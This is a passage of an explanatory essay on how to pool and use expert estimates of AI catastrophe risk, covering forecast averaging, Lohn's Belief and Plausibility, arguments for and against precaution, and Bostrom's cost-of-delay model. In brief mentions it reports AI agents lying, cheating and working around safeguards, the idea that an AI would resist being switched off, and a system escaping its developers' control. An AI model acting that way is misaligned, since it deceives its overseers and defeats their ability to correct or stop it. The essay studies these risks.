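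The geometric mean also has a better forecasting record. Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found the geometric mean more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better. On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. The difference is small, and giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than changing the type of average did.

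It is unclear how far this record applies to AI catastrophe. Errors that could change a decision about a rare disaster barely affect a Brier score. Forecasting 5% for an event with a true chance of 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.0016.

A more theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether one pools the experts' probabilities before or after they take account of new evidence, provided they agree on the evidence's strength. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose two experts put the risk at 10% and 0.1%, and agree that a new finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The finding multiplies each expert's odds by ten. With the geometric mean, the pooled probability rises from about 1% to 9.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 34.7% if one pools first and then updates, but 26.8% if the experts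 update first.

A defender of the arithmetic mean can explain the mismatch. If one of the two experts is right and we don't know which, the finding should also make us trust the first expert more, because that expert considered the finding more likely. Raising that expert's weight accordingly gives 34.7% in either order. The argument from new evidence therefore works only if the experts' weights should stay fixed.

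The geometric mean also works badly with estimates of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled odds zero, unless another respondent answers 100%, in which case the pooled odds are undefined. The AI Impacts survey received both answers, so an analyst would have to replace them with less extreme figures. If 5% of respondents had answered 0%, replacing their answers with one in a million instead of one in a thousand would cut the pooled odds by about 30%.

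### Averaging for a decision

The arithmetic mean is exactly right when experts rely on different theories, exactly one of which is correct, and each theory is equally likely to be correct. If two such experts give 10% and 0.1%, the probability of the event is half of 10% plus half of 0.1%, or 5.05%.

Suppose you can have 10 units of value for certain, or a gamble that pays 500 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth about 25 units by the arithmetic mean, so you should take it, but only about 5 by the geometric mean, so you should refuse it. Now let the second expert's estimate fall to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to about 1 in 95,000, and you would have to refuse the gamble even if the prize were a thousand times larger. That seems wrong when one of two experts you trust equally still thinks you have a 10% chance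 of winning.

Expected-value reasoning leads to the same rule. One could value the $10 billion precaution by calculating its benefit under each of the ten experts' estimates and averaging the results, which again gives $25 billion.

This argument is weaker when the experts have already considered one another's reasons. They may then be making different errors in judging the same evidence, and there is no reason to suppose that exactly one of them is right. The weight given to an estimate of one in a billion should also depend on why the expert is so confident. An expert who has decisive information deserves far more weight than a colleague who estimates 10%, but one who is merely overconfident deserves far less.

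The disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues studied looks more like a clash of theories, since after eight weeks of discussion the groups still differed about how the world works. That favours the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't show that the two theories are equally likely. Someone who thinks the sceptics are ten times as likely to be right would get 1.9% rather than the 10% that comes from weighting the theories equally.

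Even when the arithmetic mean gives the right probability for a single event, it can give the wrong answer for other quantities. Suppose two experts put an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%. The first estimate implies that it will last 10 years on average, and the second 1,000. If each expert is equally likely to be right, its expected lifetime is 505 years. Averaging the two risks first gives 5.05% a year, and a lifetime of only about 20 years. The same problem arises in Thorstad's model, because the value of the future there is v/r. A longtermist who is unsure how high the risk will be in every century should average the possible values of the future, not the risks.

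Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities gives the right answer. Suppose a dealer gives one card each to Ann, Bob and Carol from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Ann and Bob look only at their own cards, and each privately tells you the chance that Carol will win. Both say 50%. Ann would have said 0% if she had the king, so she doesn't have it, and neither does Bob. Carol is therefore certain to win, although every average of 50% and 50% is 50%. Ann and Bob each know something the other doesn't, and you can combine what they know only because you know how they reached their estimates.

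### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a single probability. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

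Lohn thinks a single probability doesn't show this ignorance. A concerned expert who gives 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, or almost no evidence at all. In one example, a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% both have a Belief in catastrophe of only 0.05%. The sceptic has much more evidence that catastrophe won't happen, so their disagreement is about the case for safety. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

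Lohn shows how the answers combine using two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. In the first case, they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance. If their evidence is independent, the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, which is higher than either expert's own figure. Plausibility is 100%, because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

Now suppose each expert assigns the remainder to catastrophe not happening. The experts agree on catastrophe to degree 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety to degree 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, the two rules nearly agree, with a Belief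 of about 8% and a Plausibility just under 60%.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because the calculation starts from even odds and treats both estimates as independent evidence against catastrophe. The result depends heavily on that starting point. If both experts had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of about 81%.

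AI experts have often read the same arguments, so their estimates are unlikely to be independent. The problem is even clearer with language models. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He warns that the answers are not independent judgements, because the models probably reproduce material from their training data, including published expert surveys. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond those surveys.

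Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. When there is no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. If the two experts treat the remaining probability as confidence in safety, the pooled estimate would be about 17%. Applying the analyst's 30% reliability then gives a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 75%.

Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable. His main aim is to make the uncertainty easier to understand and communicate. The two figures can also leave a decision open. If a precaution is worth taking only above a 5% probability, a Belief of 3% is too low to justify it, but a Plausibility of 32% is high enough. A government would go by the Belief if it wanted evidence of danger before spending money, and by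 the Plausibility if it wanted evidence of safety before declining to spend.

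## Should a worried minority of experts be enough to justify precaution?

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) that people should take precautions when the stakes are this high and nobody can be confident that AI is safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a state that restricts AI owes its citizens a better justification than experts' guesses.

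### Chappell's case for caution

Chappell doesn't know which method of estimating extinction risk is best, so he gives some weight to each of three. One is to look at humanity's long record of survival, which suggests that the risk is tiny. Another is to ask the experts on each danger, and the third is to consider what happened to earlier hominids when more intelligent competitors appeared. He is responding to model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the reasoning behind an estimate is sound, on top of the uncertainty the estimate itself expresses.

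Giving even a little weight to a method that produces a high estimate can greatly raise someone's overall estimate of the risk. Someone who gives 10% weight to a method that puts the risk at 10%, and otherwise thinks the risk negligible, arrives at 1%. To get below 0.1%, they would have to be more than 99% sure that the method is wrong. Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for this century and leans towards 1%, though he admits that the figures are basically made up. His figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, so the figure for AI alone would be lower.

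His argument about AI in particular has four premises:

1. It is only a matter of time before someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, and a reasonable person gives it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose control of their future to machines.
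4. Humanity should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that people can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, but leaves open which measures. His 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of causing disaster, the risk over the decade would be 0.1%.

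A commenter called fergusq rejected the first premise, arguing that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% and that language models are the wrong kind of technology to raise it. Chappell replied that the present decade is not typical. He thought no one could credibly deny that it would be among the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence arrives. If each of those periods were equally likely to be the one that leads to superintelligence, the chance for this one would be 1%.

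Fergusq also argued that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. This objection was stronger when such research was purely theoretical. In 2026, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, so researchers have plenty to study, though the effect of their work on the risk is still hard to measure.

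### The case against relying on the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Another is to use a theory, as astronomers use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. They argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI, and that nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

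Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to explain why a forecaster with neither couldn't rely on a good track record instead. Both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that it never goes below 1%, so it gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's answers are wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

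These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would mostly cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The missing reference class is the more serious problem, because a good record on other rare events might not carry over to AI.

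Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, such as AI developers' interest in believing their work is safe, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

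That view of the burden of proof comes from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for example, it would have to explain to everyone who benefits from open models why they should give them up because of a speculative risk.

The principle can also count against AI developers. A company that builds something that might kill everyone exposes people to a danger they never accepted, and they could reasonably reject the company's belief that the product is safe. Governments already make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drug regulators have real disasters to learn from.

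Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treats an unknown risk as a low one. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* says the economist Tyler Cowen makes this mistake when he argues that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that the risk is low, but they recommend policies that do good on balance even if it is negligible. One commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. The commenter added that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own prediction that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

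Another reader pointed out that a government can't work out what a particular policy would achieve from the probability of catastrophe alone. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two experts who both say 5% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

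Narayanan and Kapoor have more recently accepted that precaution can be warranted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they say that it needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm, and an even stronger one if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm or if a government bypasses the normal legislative process. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure. They oppose trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They argue that governments would need ever more control over research and publication to enforce such a policy.

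They would rather make society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. These measures mainly protect against people who misuse AI. They would do less against a system that escaped its developers' control and could look for other ways to cause harm. Many of the highest estimates are based on that danger.

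### Which experts to trust

Deference means adopting another person's credence because of their expertise rather than their arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

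Experts have no track record of predicting AI catastrophe, and their credentials don't settle whom to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but LeCun dismisses the idea.

Goldman cautioned that agreement among experts is weak evidence if they don't judge independently. A guru's hundred disciples add no support to the guru's opinion if they would have agreed with any opinion the guru held. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of the safety community, but that community's critics may also have taken their views from one another.

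The worried experts may not be a minority. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both. Far fewer experts think catastrophe is likely than think it deserves attention.

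Critics often bring up the experts' interests. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Fergusq thought AI companies would claim that human-level AI was near whether or not they believed it, because they need investors' money. These are good reasons to discount what executives say about how powerful their products will become, but weaker reasons to discount a call for restraint. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. A slowdown could cost all three money, although each would benefit if only his rivals slowed down. Many worried academics, including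 Hinton and Bengio, have no company to promote.

Many AI experts don't know the arguments about AI catastrophe well. Field found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Among respondents familiar with research on how to supervise very capable AI, 15% thought that people could always just turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the others.

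Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but his evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence tended to reject the claim that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a short passage on either the dangers of advanced technology or an unrelated AI topic, and found no clear effect on their views. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to take part.

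Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, also tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that deep disagreement among experts is a sign of an immature field. They accept that immaturity usually makes a technology safer, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies, they say, can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists setting off ever larger explosions while they still disagree about the basic principles.

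If they are right, the lack of consensus is not reassuring. But it also counts against their near-certainty, because nobody in an immature field has a well-tested theory for predicting catastrophe.

### Would the same reasoning justify banning vaccines?

A few doctors believe that common vaccines do serious harm. If a worried minority is enough to justify precaution, a health minister could ban vaccination by citing them. The Planned Obsolescence post takes this objection seriously, although its author is worried about AI. The author compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true, and thinks that letting governments rely on looser evidence would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation.

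A worried minority deserves less weight once there is good evidence against its claims. Researchers have tested established vaccines on very large numbers of people and found the worried doctors' claims false, but nobody has been able to test whether superintelligence would be safe.

A new vaccine is a harder case, because no trial can rule out harm that takes decades to appear. Suppose the vaccine would save a million lives, and a minority of experts give a 1% chance that it will eventually kill ten million people. Even if that estimate is right, the expected harm is 100,000 deaths, so a government should still approve the vaccine. It would be a mistake to consider the minority's fears without counting the people who would die without the vaccine.

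This answers the objection in principle, but the author worries about what officials would do in practice. A minister who dislikes vaccines might not do the calculation honestly, and strict standards of evidence make cheating harder. But those standards can also take a very long time to meet. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to reach something like a consensus. The author fears that a similar delay with AI could get people killed, but hopes that rapid progress will also produce evidence and agreement more quickly.

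### Precautionary principles and other rules

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak version, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under a strong version, nobody may go ahead with a dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe.

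In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is already part of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content. Most sceptics could accept the weak version, since it requires only cost-effective measures. But a government can't judge whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how much risk the measure removes, so it can't avoid the dispute about probabilities.

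The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market for further tests, some patients it would have saved will die. Approving the drug could also do serious harm, so a rule against anything that might do serious harm forbids both approving and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only one of the dangers. He makes an exception for some catastrophic risks, where it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case if nobody can assign probabilities.

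The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would favour stopping AI if only continuing risked extinction. But humanity could also die out in a pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented, so both options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. The rule also ignores probability, so Pascal's mugger could exploit it with a sufficiently horrible story. John Rawls, who defended maximin for choosing the basic principles of a just society, thought it suitable only when people care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum. That condition doesn't hold for patients with fatal diseases that AI might cure.

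A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a decision-maker got and what the best choice would have given them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) applies this rule to dangers that nobody has thought of by giving them a weight. Suppose pausing AI development would bring a regret of 10 if only the known possibilities mattered, but going ahead could bring a regret of 1,000 through some unforeseen danger. If that danger has a weight of 2%, its weighted regret is 20 and a government should pause, but if the weight is 0.5%, the weighted regret is 5 and the government should go ahead. A sceptic and a worried expert would disagree about the weight just as they disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

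### The cost of delay

The main harm from slowing AI down may be the deaths that AI would have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, average life expectancy rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

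The model compares launching immediately with never launching, but a government could also wait while researchers make AI safer. When Bostrom allows for this, the best delay is often a few years. The delay should be shorter if safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

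A rough calculation shows how much the estimate of risk matters. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, and we can first assume that superintelligence could have saved them all. A 5% risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, so a year's work that removed a fifth of that risk would save 80 million lives and justify the delay. If the risk is 0.1%, removing all of it would save only 8 million. If superintelligence could have saved only a tenth of those who died during the delay, 6.2 million lives would be lost by waiting, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would accept the delay only if it removed more than three-quarters of the risk.

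The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today. If future generations matter too, a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with extinction. Häggström also doubts that people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction for the prospect of living to 1,000, and thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to secret military projects, or computing power might build up during the pause and make progress dangerously fast once it ended.

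### Measures that are worthwhile at any estimate

People can support some measures without agreeing on whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 5%. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides of the debate already support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also argue that reducing uncertainty should be a main goal of policy, which fits Chappell's call for more research.

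These measures may be far from enough if the risk is high. Someone who puts it at 25% would welcome better audits but would also want governments to be able to stop a dangerous project. *Radical Optionality* proposes building some of that ability in advance. It argues that AI could transform the world within ten years, that nobody knows which powers or dangers it will bring, and that governments need years to develop the expertise to oversee it. A government that prepares now can still decide later how strict to be.

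Preparation carries a risk even if a government never uses its new powers, because later governments might misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask supporters of strong intervention to specify its limits, including whether they would ban open models or require approval for every new release. A government could also announce in advance what evidence would lead it to act. But experts would have to agree on what that evidence showed, and participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study expected even one of their best questions to reduce their disagreement only slightly.
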